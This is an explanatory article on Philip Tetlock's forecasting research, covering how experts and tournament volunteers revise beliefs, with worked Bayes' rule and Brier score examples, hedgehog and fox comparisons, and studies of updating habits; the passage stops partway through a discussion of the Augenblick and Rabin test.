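# Confirmation bias and belief updating in Tetlock's forecasting research

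## How Tetlock measures whether people change their minds

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people predict political and economic events, and what happens to their beliefs when the predictions fail. Since the 1980s, he and his colleagues have asked experts, and later thousands of volunteers, to put numerical probabilities on events such as elections, wars and changes of government, and have compared the forecasts with what happened. Two books present most of the work: *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), on professional experts, and *Superforecasting* (2015, with the journalist Dan Gardner), on volunteers in a forecasting tournament. The work is usually summarized as showing that experts forecast badly, but the same method can also show whether and how much people revise a belief when evidence goes against it. Psychologists have long suspected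 that people do this poorly. The best-known reason is confirmation bias, the habit of handling evidence in ways that favor what one already believes.

Tetlock's work grew out of American arguments about the Soviet Union in 1984, when he had just won tenure at Berkeley and the old Soviet leaders were dying one after another. As he recalled in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line was driving Moscow back toward Stalinism, and perhaps toward nuclear war. Conservatives thought that the United States could contain and deter the Soviet Union but that the Soviet system would not change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev took power and began reforms that ended with the country's dissolution in 1991. Neither camp had expected this, yet both felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the change,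 while liberals said that the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have come anyway.

Events did not correct the advisers' views, because each camp could fit whatever happened into what it already believed. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) uses an old term for this, an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure". In Tetlock's vocabulary, hedgehogs apply one big theory everywhere, while foxes combine many partial ideas.

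The episode alone does not establish that anyone reasoned badly, because both explanations depend on how the Soviet Union would have fared if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which nobody can observe. One of them may well be right. But it looks suspicious that hardly anyone conceded anything to the other side. In a seminar published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described concessions that people could make without switching sides. A liberal who dislikes Reagan could allow that the Soviet Union might still exist without him, and a conservative who admires him could allow that it might have fallen apart anyway. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, also gave a numerical example, in which a supporter of the nuclear agreement with Iran might go from 85% confidence that Iran will not cheat to 75% or 60%.

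Shifts of that size don't show up in ordinary political talk. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "this might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Such vague language also makes it easier to use belief-system defenses, which are arguments that a failed prediction does not count against the view behind it. Tetlock therefore asks for numerical probabilities before the outcome is known.

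### Four errors

People can mishandle new evidence in at least four ways that are easy to confuse. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. Belief perseverance is the outcome in which a belief stays largely unchanged after evidence against it has arrived. Confirmation bias can cause belief perseverance, but each can occur without the other. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of belief updating in the tournament, notes that people who find only evidence that suits their view may make their estimates more extreme, moving them a good deal further in the direction they already favored. A person may also leave an estimate unchanged simply because it seems good enough.

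Underreaction means revising a belief in the direction the evidence warrants, but too little. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as conservative in this sense. Overreaction means revising a belief too much. It can happen when recent or vivid news leads people to neglect duller information, such as how often events of a given kind usually happen. Some economists also see overreaction in the volatility of stock prices.

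A useful measure of belief updating can't count every change of mind as good, because the people who overreact most would score highest. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication and radio show, that slowness to change one's mind is among the more common errors in analysis. But he also said in the Effective Altruism conversation that people are too conservative at some times and too jumpy at others. US intelligence training stresses the danger of reacting too little, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that this could push analysts into reacting too much.

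### Two research programs

Most of the evidence comes from two programs. The expert study grew out of small forecasting tournaments that Tetlock began in the mid-1980s, at first with specialists on the Soviet Union. It drew heavily on forecasts from 1988 and 1992. By the time *Expert Political Judgment* appeared in 2005, he had collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock and colleagues recount that these professionals were wary and he had to promise them anonymity, so the study had no public winners or losers.

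The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip E. Tetlock* page. The project ran from 2011 to 2015 and won the tournament. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) described a plan for 2,400 volunteers. The project recruited forecasters through mailing lists, personal connections, blogs and press coverage. It required them to have finished, or nearly finished, a bachelor's degree and to take a set of psychological tests before each season.

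In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock sets two standards for good judgment. A person's beliefs should match the world, and they should be consistent with one another and change in response to evidence. These standards need separate measures because a person can revise their beliefs sensibly and still be wrong through bad luck, or be right for no good reason.

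### Bayes' rule

For the revising of beliefs the standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that fixes how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The investment research firm CXO Advisory, in its summary of the 2005 book, describes Bayesian updating as the benchmark of chapter 4, "Honoring Reputational Bets". A reputational bet is an expert's advance statement of how likely an outcome is if their own view is right, and how likely it is if a rival view is right. Together with the expert's confidence in their own view, that makes three numbers, and three are enough:

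confidence afterward = (c × a) / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

Here c is the expert's confidence in their own view beforehand, a is the probability of the outcome if that view is right, and b is its probability if the rival view is right.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a regime is stable and gives a 20% chance to the rival view that it is brittle. The expert says in advance that large defections from the ruling party have a 20% chance if the regime is stable and a 60% chance if it is brittle. The probability that the regime is stable and the defections happen is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability that it is brittle and they happen is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the defections do happen, the expert's confidence should fall from 80% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. The odds on the expert's view fall from 4:1 to 4:3 because the defections were three times as likely under the rival view.

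The expert still favors the original view after this. Sticking with a theory after one failed prediction is not in itself an error. A second, independent surprise of the same strength would lower the expert's confidence to about 31%, and the expert should then favor the other view.

The 0.28 in the calculation is also the probability this expert should have given to defections before anything happened. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that a natural Bayesian weighs how probable an outcome is both if their view is right and if it is wrong. An expert who said 20% would be treating the regime's stability as a fact.

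Knowing that the correct answer is 57% makes the errors easier to tell apart. An expert who stays at 80% shows belief perseverance, one who moves to 72% has underreacted, and one who drops to 30% has overreacted. Confirmation bias is harder to spot. Suppose the expert decides in hindsight that the probability of defections under a stable regime should have been 50% rather than 20%. The formula then gives a confidence of 77%. The arithmetic is correct, but the belief has barely changed because the expert used a biased input. An expert who stated these probabilities beforehand cannot revise them unnoticed.

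Bayes' rule tests only whether experts' beliefs are consistent with their own estimates, so someone with absurd ideas about what each theory implies can pass and still be wrong. The formula above also assumes that one of the two views is true, which matters for the puzzle that started the work. If liberals and conservatives had both thought that radical Soviet reform had a 5% chance, whichever camp's theory was right, the formula would have left everyone's confidence unchanged when the reform happened. An outcome that is equally unlikely under both theories doesn't favor either one, though it might be a reason to look for a third.

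### The tournament's daily score

Scoring a tournament does not require knowing what theory a forecaster holds. The Good Judgment Project scored the probabilities themselves, with a formula that dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. For a question with two possible answers, Atanasov and colleagues give it as:

Brier score = 2(1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be true. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2, so a low score is good. A forecast of 50% earns 0.5 whatever happens. Some other scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a person who calls an event certain and is wrong. The Brier score is more lenient, as Tetlock noted at the Edge seminar, and a forecaster can eventually recover from such a mistake.

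The project scored a person's forecast on a question for each day, starting from their first forecast, and averaged the daily scores. It carried an old forecast forward until the forecaster changed it, so leaving a forecast alone counted as making it again each day.

Suppose a question stays open for 90 days and asks whether some event will happen by the deadline. Anna says 25% on the first day and never returns. Ben also says 25%, cuts it to 10% after 30 days, and cuts it to 2% after 60. These are the daily scores for each forecast:

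| Probability given to the event | Daily score if it does not happen | Daily score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 1.620 |
| 2% | 0.0008 | 1.921 |

If the event does not happen, Anna averages 0.125 and Ben about 0.049. Ben could justify his cuts without any news, because each day that passes without the event leaves less time for it. In the Effective Altruism conversation, Tetlock said that forecasters should gradually lower their probabilities on questions with a deadline, but that they sometimes lower them too fast and their scores suffer when something happens at the last minute. If the event happens on the final day, Anna averages 1.125 and Ben about 1.56. Over a long run of questions like this one, Ben's habit scores better than Anna's as long as the event happens on the last day in fewer than about 15% of them.

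So a stale forecast costs something only if it is less accurate than the forecast that would have replaced it, and movement as such earns nothing. A little algebra shows how much is at stake. Suppose a person now believes that an event has probability p but leaves an old forecast of q standing. Their expected score for the day is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first term is the expected penalty from uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot avoid. The second is the penalty for the gap between belief and forecast, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians therefore call the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who has come to believe 2% but leaves the forecast at 25% adds about 0.106 per day to their expected penalty, while someone who believes 58% and leaves it at 60% adds only 0.0008. Unnecessary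 changes also add to the penalty. If the right figure stays at 25% and a forecaster keeps moving between 20% and 30%, the changes add 0.005 a day.

The score does not show why a forecast stayed the same. A forecaster may leave a forecast at 25% because of belief perseverance, a considered judgment that nothing has changed, or a busy month at work. Atanasov and colleagues assume that forecasts are a reasonable proxy for beliefs. That seems fair for forecasts that people actively entered, but less so for those that the scoring system carried forward.

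The project filled in missing scores with the average score of the other forecasters in the same experimental condition, both for days before a person's first forecast on a question and for every day of a question they skipped. If Anna, Ben and their peers averaged 0.125 over the first 30 days, a latecomer who joined on day 31 at 10% and later moved to 2% would end up with the same score as Ben. The aim was to encourage people to take on questions where they thought they could beat the average, and to update whenever they could improve a forecast. In their analysis of updating, Atanasov and colleagues left out the filled-in scores for skipped questions. They also converted the remaining scores to a common scale within each question, so that nobody could look skilled by picking easy questions.

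Forecasters learned these rules at the start of each season and could see their scores and rank throughout. A leaderboard displayed the fifty most accurate in each experimental condition. At the end of a season, the project named the top 2% superforecasters and invited them to work in small teams the following year. Their updating habits later drew much of the attention. Payment did not depend on accuracy or on how often people updated. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first two seasons and $250 in the last two. Forecasters competed for rank, which is not quite the same as minimizing their expected score, because someone far down the table has some reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. With more than a hundred questions in a season, though, gambling was probably a poor way to reach the top.

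## Interviews with experts whose predictions failed

Tetlock interviewed experts about their failed predictions because a forecasting record can show when someone changed a probability but not how they interpreted being wrong. In the second of two studies in his 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, specialists gave probabilities for what would happen over the next five years in the Soviet Union, South Africa or Canada. By the end of those periods, the Soviet Communist Party had lost power, white minority rule in South Africa was ending, and Quebec was still part of Canada. Tetlock re-interviewed about 78% of the participants and asked how much they still trusted the interpretation of events behind their forecasts.

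On a 9-point scale, experts who had been wrong gave an average answer of 6.5, and experts who had been right gave 6.8. Failure should usually lower confidence and success should raise it, so two groups that started out about equally sure should have ended up further apart. The comparison is rough because it doesn't show how much any one expert's confidence changed. The missing 22% may also have included the people who changed their minds most.

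Tetlock also asked how far the experts agreed with various belief-system defenses. In most cases, experts who had been wrong agreed more than those who had been right. This difference is more informative than the level of agreement, because experts who sincerely think politics is unpredictable should think so whether or not their own forecast came true. The exceptions were the near-miss defense in Canada and the timing defense in South Africa. The Canadian exception makes sense because Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point, and even an expert who had correctly expected Canada to hold together could see how close it had been. The South African exception may have arisen because few people by the mid-1990s could have argued that lasting white rule was still to come.

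The defenses appealed most to experts with a strong need for closure and simplicity, meaning that they liked definite answers and disliked ambiguity. Tetlock's later chapter on this research, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), also links this need to overconfidence and belief perseverance.

In Study 1, by contrast, experts looking at the past tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone otherwise when those claims threatened their own explanations of events. A need for closure again made the tendency stronger. For example, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the Cold War peaceful has a reason to deny that any crisis almost ended in nuclear war. Forecasts from 1997 fit this pattern. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*,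 found that people who considered deterrence fragile also saw more moments when the Cold War could have escalated, with a correlation of 0.79.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. An expert who expected Soviet hardliners to keep power presumably thought they were strong, and would naturally conclude that their coup in August 1991 had nearly succeeded. That conclusion protects the expert's theory, but it also follows from it. The experts' double standard is harder to excuse. Collins notes that the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book commonly said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, while almost nobody said the same of rivals' failed predictions.

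### Hedgehogs, foxes and seven defenses

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock placed experts on the hedgehog–fox scale with a questionnaire about how they think. It included items on the need for closure and asked experts to classify themselves using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's definitions of the two types of thinker. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that, when explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used words such as "but" and "although".

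According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Tetlock organized the book around the fox-hedgehog scale because it came out of the data. Thinking style predicted accuracy, while education, years of experience and access to classified information did not significantly predict it. But the scale is a little circular as an explanation of belief updating. People are classed as foxes partly because they say they are open to other views, so we should expect them to revise their beliefs more. The size of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one.

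Accounts of the book usually put the number of forecasts at about 28,000, but the bookseller Herder gives 82,000 for the Spanish edition. Both figures can be right because, as Collins explains, experts typically divided their probability among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. Some 27,000 or 28,000 questions answered this way would produce about 82,000 separate probabilities.

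The fourth chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* catalogs seven defenses, which LeCompte lists in CXO Advisory's review of the book. In the table, the Iraq examples come from the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, and the others are illustrations.

| Defense | Example |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I said growth would follow if the government freed prices, and it never really freed them." |
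| An outside shock interfered | "The economy was on course until the earthquake." |
| It nearly happened | "With better planning, the Moscow coup of 1991 would have succeeded." |
| The timing was off | "Inspectors will still find the weapons in Iraq, so be patient." |
| Politics is hopelessly unpredictable | "Nobody could have forecast this, so my miss proves nothing." |
| It was the right mistake | "It was safer to overestimate Saddam Hussein's arsenal than to underestimate it." |
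| It was bad luck | "I said 90%, and the other 10% came up." |

Any of these defenses can be true. Earthquakes do happen, and someone who gives events a 90% chance should be wrong one time in ten. Tetlock leaves open whether the defenses are rational, with good reason. He and his colleagues later pointed out that history runs only once, so nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was really 5% or almost nothing. At 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years, so an expert who warned of that risk can reasonably say that the absence of war did not prove them wrong.

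A defense that is plausible once can become implausible when an expert uses it repeatedly. If an expert makes 20 unrelated forecasts at 90% and those probabilities are accurate, the chance of getting eight or more wrong is less than one in 2,000. The claim that a failed prediction will eventually come true is harder to check because it has no deadline.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest judging an expert's defense of a failed prediction by what the expert does next. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described research programs as having a hard core of assumptions surrounded by a "protective belt" of adjustable ones. Everyone sometimes adjusts the outer assumptions, but this becomes a problem when the adjustments only deflect criticism and never lead to a new claim that could turn out false.

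In the researchers' own study, specialists beat non-specialists at forecasting which countries would declare nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Defenders of expertise could blame the rushed conditions for the border result, but the nuclear specialists had worked just as fast, at about one country a minute, and had still done well. The researchers thought it more plausible that the science behind bomb-making is better developed than the science of secession, though defenders of expertise would have to show that.

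### How far the experts moved

An expert could agree with an excuse for a failed prediction and still change their mind. Tetlock used reputational bets to measure how much experts changed their minds, comparing their confidence after the outcome with the confidence that Bayes' rule required.

When events went against them, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by an average of 19% of the required amount and foxes by 59%, as both Collins and LeCompte report. When events went their way, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%, according to LeCompte. Some hedgehogs became surer of the view that had just failed, so the 19% average probably includes both experts who conceded something and experts who became more confident.

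These percentages are easier to understand in the earlier example, where an expert is 80% sure that a regime is stable and is watching for defections from the ruling party.

| Outcome | Confidence required by Bayes' rule | Typical fox | Typical hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defections happen | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| No defections | 89% | 85% | 87% |

At 76%, the hedgehog is reasoning as if they had given defections a 47% chance under a stable regime, when they had said 20%. The fox has also raised that figure, but only to about 30%. So both have changed their beliefs less than their original estimates required.

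The bottom row matters as much as the top one. The expert gave defections a 28% chance. The two required changes, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly zero. This is always true under Bayes' rule, because people who expect the next piece of evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident. The typical fox's average change is also very close to zero, because foxes fall short of the required change by about the same proportion in both directions. Averaged over both possible outcomes, the typical hedgehog gains about four percentage points of confidence from each such test.

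On these figures, foxes are conservative in Ward Edwards's sense, because they underreact to both good and bad news. Hedgehogs accept most of the good news and little of the bad, which is much closer to confirmation bias. An expert who updates this way could become nearly certain of a theory that deserves no more confidence than it had at the start.

The benchmark is not completely fair to hedgehogs, who make bolder bets. Suppose a hedgehog had given defections only a 5% chance under a stable regime. By Bayes' rule, the hedgehog's confidence that the regime was stable should then have fallen from 80% to 25%. Making 19% of that change would mean moving about ten points, close to the 13 points the fox in the table moved. Hedgehogs may therefore concede more in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. Still, people who make bold bets should concede a lot when they fail, and boldness does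 not explain why the same people made 80% of the required change after a success.

The bets also may not have reflected how the experts normally think. Collins reports that few of them considered rival views unless asked, and that they nearly always worked out the odds as if their own reading of the world were correct. Some of the probabilities they gave for the rival view may have been rough guesses made for the interviewer. If so, an expert who later ignored those numbers was abandoning an estimate they had never taken very seriously. That would be a milder fault than clinging to a disproved theory, though it also means they had not considered what would count against their own view.

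### Double standards and hindsight

The bets show how much people changed their beliefs, which could reflect caution or stubbornness as much as a bias in handling evidence. The closest test of confirmation bias itself is in the book's fifth chapter, where Tetlock looked at how experts judge new evidence about the past. They were stricter with evidence that contradicted their views than with evidence that supported them. According to LeCompte, they selectively questioned whether the evidence was authentic, whether it was representative, and what motives lay behind it. An expert faced with an embarrassing memo from an archive might ask whether it is a forgery, whether a hundred other memos say the opposite, and who chose to publish it. These are good questions, but they apply equally to a memo that supports the expert's view.

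Both foxes and hedgehogs had double standards. Foxes admitted theirs reluctantly, while hedgehogs defended theirs by arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve special scrutiny. This defense has some merit, because forgery or error is a more likely explanation for a claim that contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence. But someone who is only being rigorous should still accept unwelcome evidence when it is strong and resist it when it is weak. Hedgehogs responded less than foxes did to the quality of the evidence against them, which is hard to explain as rigor.

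Distorted memory also helps to protect beliefs. Experts recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and their rivals' as less accurate, a pattern psychologists call hindsight bias. Hedgehogs distorted more than foxes. The bias can prevent updating altogether, because an expert who said 20% but remembers saying 60% sees nothing to explain. One hedgehog suggested to Tetlock that the bias might be useful for clearing clutter from the mind.

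Hedgehogs also tended to see the distant past as inevitable but the recent past, in which their own forecasts had failed, as full of accidents. This matches the pattern in the two 1998 studies, where experts thought history had to happen as it did when their theory explained it, but could easily have gone differently when their theory had failed to predict it.

### The case for hedgehogs

Hedgehogs were also less accurate than foxes. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from the book on a measure where the average expert gets zero and higher is better. A simple model that cautiously extended recent trends scored 0.035, foxes 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own specialty than outside it, as one would expect if they used their knowledge mainly to defend a theory.

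Hedgehogs objected that the scoring was unfair, and Tetlock devoted a chapter to adjusting it. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly large credit closed it. Extra points for bold predictions that came true did not close it, because hedgehogs made too many confident predictions that failed. Some hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a time and that long-run trends would prove them right. But the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so most of them would have to be wrong about the long run too.

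Later rescoring shows that near misses can matter a great deal when the event that nearly happened is big enough. In the study of long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues recoded Iran as if it had acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' advantage over non-specialists on questions about the spread of nuclear weapons grew slightly. A nuclear war would have reversed the specialists' advantage on war forecasts, because they had been more dismissive of the risk. On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the specialists scored 0.01 on these forecasts and the non-specialists 0.06. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the non-specialists 0.73.

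The economist John Cochrane made a different defense in 2011. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how a large stimulus would change GDP. On this view, a simple theory is valuable because it isolates one cause, and an economist can understand taxes without knowing who will win the next election.

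Gardner and Tetlock answered in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*. They agreed that the idea deserved a test but noted that one would be hard to run. Governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster described it, so a forecaster who turns out wrong can say that the condition was never met. They also doubted the idea, partly because experts had been no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting the results. That reason seems to miss Cochrane's point, since economists could be bad at foreseeing a stimulus and still know what it would do. Gardner and Tetlock's practical objection is stronger, and it leaves his claim untested.

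They found it more plausible to defend hedgehogs as bold forecasters. When something dramatic happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to miss the event. Hedgehogs are also more useful in a group than alone. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because extreme errors in opposite directions canceled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. An organization could therefore benefit from stubborn experts if it had enough who disagreed with one another.

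### When open-mindedness goes wrong

Foxes had a weakness of their own, which was assigning too much total probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock found this when he tried to make experts more open-minded with scenario exercises, in which people imagine in detail several ways the future could go. Around the time of Quebec's referendum, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the possibilities into more specific stories that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. The experts' probabilities for these stories added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

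Each story seemed plausible once the experts had imagined it, and foxes were better at finding merit in all of them. The exercise usually ends by scaling the probabilities back to 100%, but that does not restore the original forecast. Suppose a fox starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. After the exercise, the breakup stories add up to 119% and the stories in which Canada survives add up to 90%. Scaling the total of 209% down to 100% puts the chance of a breakup at 57%, although nothing in Canada has changed. The effect was strongest for scenarios of change, which experts already tended to overpredict.

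Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the scenarios that did not fit their theories, and when Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, they tended to go back to their original forecasts. Foxes changed their forecasts in response to the exercise, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Similar exercises about the past helped both groups remember their own forecasts more accurately. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their total probabilities again rose well above 100%, and the foxes' totals again rose the most.

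## What tournament records and training experiments show

The Good Judgment Project let Tetlock watch people revise their forecasts while events were still unfolding, instead of asking them years later about a failed forecast. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner concluded that the best forecasters change their estimates often and by small amounts. They also found that the strongest predictor of who will become a superforecaster is perpetual beta, their term for a standing commitment to revise one's beliefs and improve one's methods, named after software that its developers never treat as finished. They rated it roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence, which came second. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the project, repeats the claim about perpetual beta in *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*.

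### Where "three times" might come from

Commitment is hard to measure, and the closest published measure is the average number of forecasts a person entered per question. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) used it to measure belief updating in 743 people who forecast in both of the tournament's first two years, on up to 199 questions. The average was 1.58, so people revised a forecast less than once on average.

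This count had a correlation of −0.49 with forecasters' Brier scores, compared with −0.22 for intelligence, so updating was a little over twice as strong a predictor. (The correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better.) In a fuller model that also included training, teamwork and political knowledge, the coefficients were −0.35 for updating and −0.24 for intelligence, a ratio of about one and a half. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of variation in accuracy associated with each predictor, and by that measure updating was about five times as strong. "Three times" is within this range, but none of these comparisons gives that figure.

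The comparison was also somewhat biased against intelligence as a predictor. The volunteers scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and a trait that varies little within a group can't predict much within it. More intelligent forecasters also updated more often, so some of the apparent effect of updating may be due to intelligence. Some people may also have come back more often because they saw on the leaderboard that they were doing well.

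Mellers and colleagues measured people's willingness to change their minds separately from how many forecasts they entered. They used a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing arguments without favoring one's own side. Its correlation with Brier scores was only −0.10. A question asking people whether they were more like a hedgehog or a fox predicted accuracy no better. Most of the volunteers described themselves as open-minded, which again left little variation in the answers. Still, returning to the question was the main predictor of accuracy in this study, and people's stated attitudes added little.

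### Small changes and frequent changes

Atanasov and colleagues measured both how many forecasts people made and how much they changed their estimates, using 515 people who worked alone and 481 questions from all four years. Someone whose first guess happens to be right has no reason to change it much, so they will look both steady and skilled if habits and accuracy are measured on the same questions. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

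Forecasters' updating habits were very stable. Update frequency on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.98 with update frequency on the other half, and the correlation for update magnitude was 0.79. On average, people in this sample entered 2.0 forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analyzed separately, entered 5.1 and changed them by 11 points. The superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams, so talent alone does not explain the difference.

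People often cite 3.5 points as the size of a superforecaster's typical change, but that cannot be the average for the whole group if the average was 11.

Small differences in superforecasters' estimates did matter, however. According to a passage in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, Barbara Mellers rounded forecasts and rescored them. Superforecasters became less accurate even with rounding to the nearest five points, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy with rounding to the nearest twenty. A superforecaster's move from 60% to 63% therefore tended to carry information.

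To compare combinations of habits, Atanasov and colleagues split the main sample at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median magnitude (19 points).

| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
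| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Calibration error is low when events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is high when people give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. The Brier score equals a fixed amount set by the difficulty of the questions, plus calibration error, minus discrimination. About 85% of the gap between the top and bottom groups came from discrimination, so the small, frequent updaters were mainly better at telling which events would happen, and only secondarily better at avoiding overconfidence.

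People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, but their advantage had shrunk considerably by their last ones. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else and pulled ahead later. The small updaters' early advantage is partly arithmetic. If two people end at 5%, the one who started at 10% makes a smaller change than the one who started at 50%, and was closer to the truth all along. Collins, in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, likewise notes that superforecasters were more accurate in their initial estimates.

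Frequent updates and small updates also tended to come from different people. Forecasters who updated often knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness and clicked on more news links. Those who made small updates had higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but did not read more news. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that how often people update reflects how much information they process, while the size of their updates reflects how well they process it.

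Forecasters who more often confirmed their forecasts, by actively re-entering the previous one, were slightly less accurate. In the researchers' model, someone who confirmed 1% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.35, compared with 0.37 for someone who confirmed 37% of the time. The link became too weak to distinguish from chance once the model included psychological tests. Confirmations are not a measure of confirmation bias, because a forecaster may search honestly for new evidence and find none.

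The same model can be used to check "three times" in another way. It estimates how much a person's standardized Brier score changes with a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait. The coefficient was −0.060 for update frequency, 0.105 for update magnitude and −0.064 for fluid intelligence. Frequency, which is closest to what Mellers and colleagues counted, was about as strong a predictor as intelligence, and magnitude was about 1.6 times as strong. Someone who updated more often and in smaller steps, by one standard deviation each, would gain roughly 2.6 times as much accuracy as someone one standard deviation more intelligent. That is close to the book's figure, but it depends on a measure of magnitude that the 2015 study did not use, and neither study measured a commitment to self-improvement. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found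 that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

### Why "make small changes" is bad advice

If small changes are mostly a sign of a good first forecast, people with bad first forecasts should not make small changes too. To test this, Atanasov and colleagues ran a simulation that took each person's actual series of forecasts, made every change up to 30% smaller or larger, and rescored the last forecast.

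A forecaster might start at 25%, rise to 45% and then drop to 9%. Making each change 30% smaller gives 25%, 39% and about 14%, while making each change 30% larger gives 25%, 51% and about 4%.

Shrinking all forecast revisions made Brier scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores by only 0.3% on average. Larger revisions would have improved scores for 65% of forecasters, and smaller ones for 25%. Even people who already made small revisions would have gained a little from larger ones.

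The forecasters underreacted slightly. The median forecaster would have benefited from changes about 10% larger, whereas the hedgehogs in Tetlock's expert study had made only 19% of the change they should have made after a failure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one concerns forecasts of events and the other confidence in a theory. But a difference this large suggests that people revise a forecast much more easily than the worldview behind it.

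Another test seems to contradict the simulation. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who follow Bayes' rule should change their minds only as much as they are learning. If p₀ is a person's first forecast, p₁, p₂ and so on are the later ones, and the series ends at 0 or 1 when the answer is known, then on average

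(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … = p₀(1 − p₀)

The left side is the total movement and the right side is the initial uncertainty. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9%, on an event that then didn't happen, has a total movement of 0.04 + 0.13 + 0.008, or about 0.178. The initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.188. In a single series, movement can be higher or lower than initial uncertainty by chance, so the test needs many series. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to know what the right forecast was on a given day.

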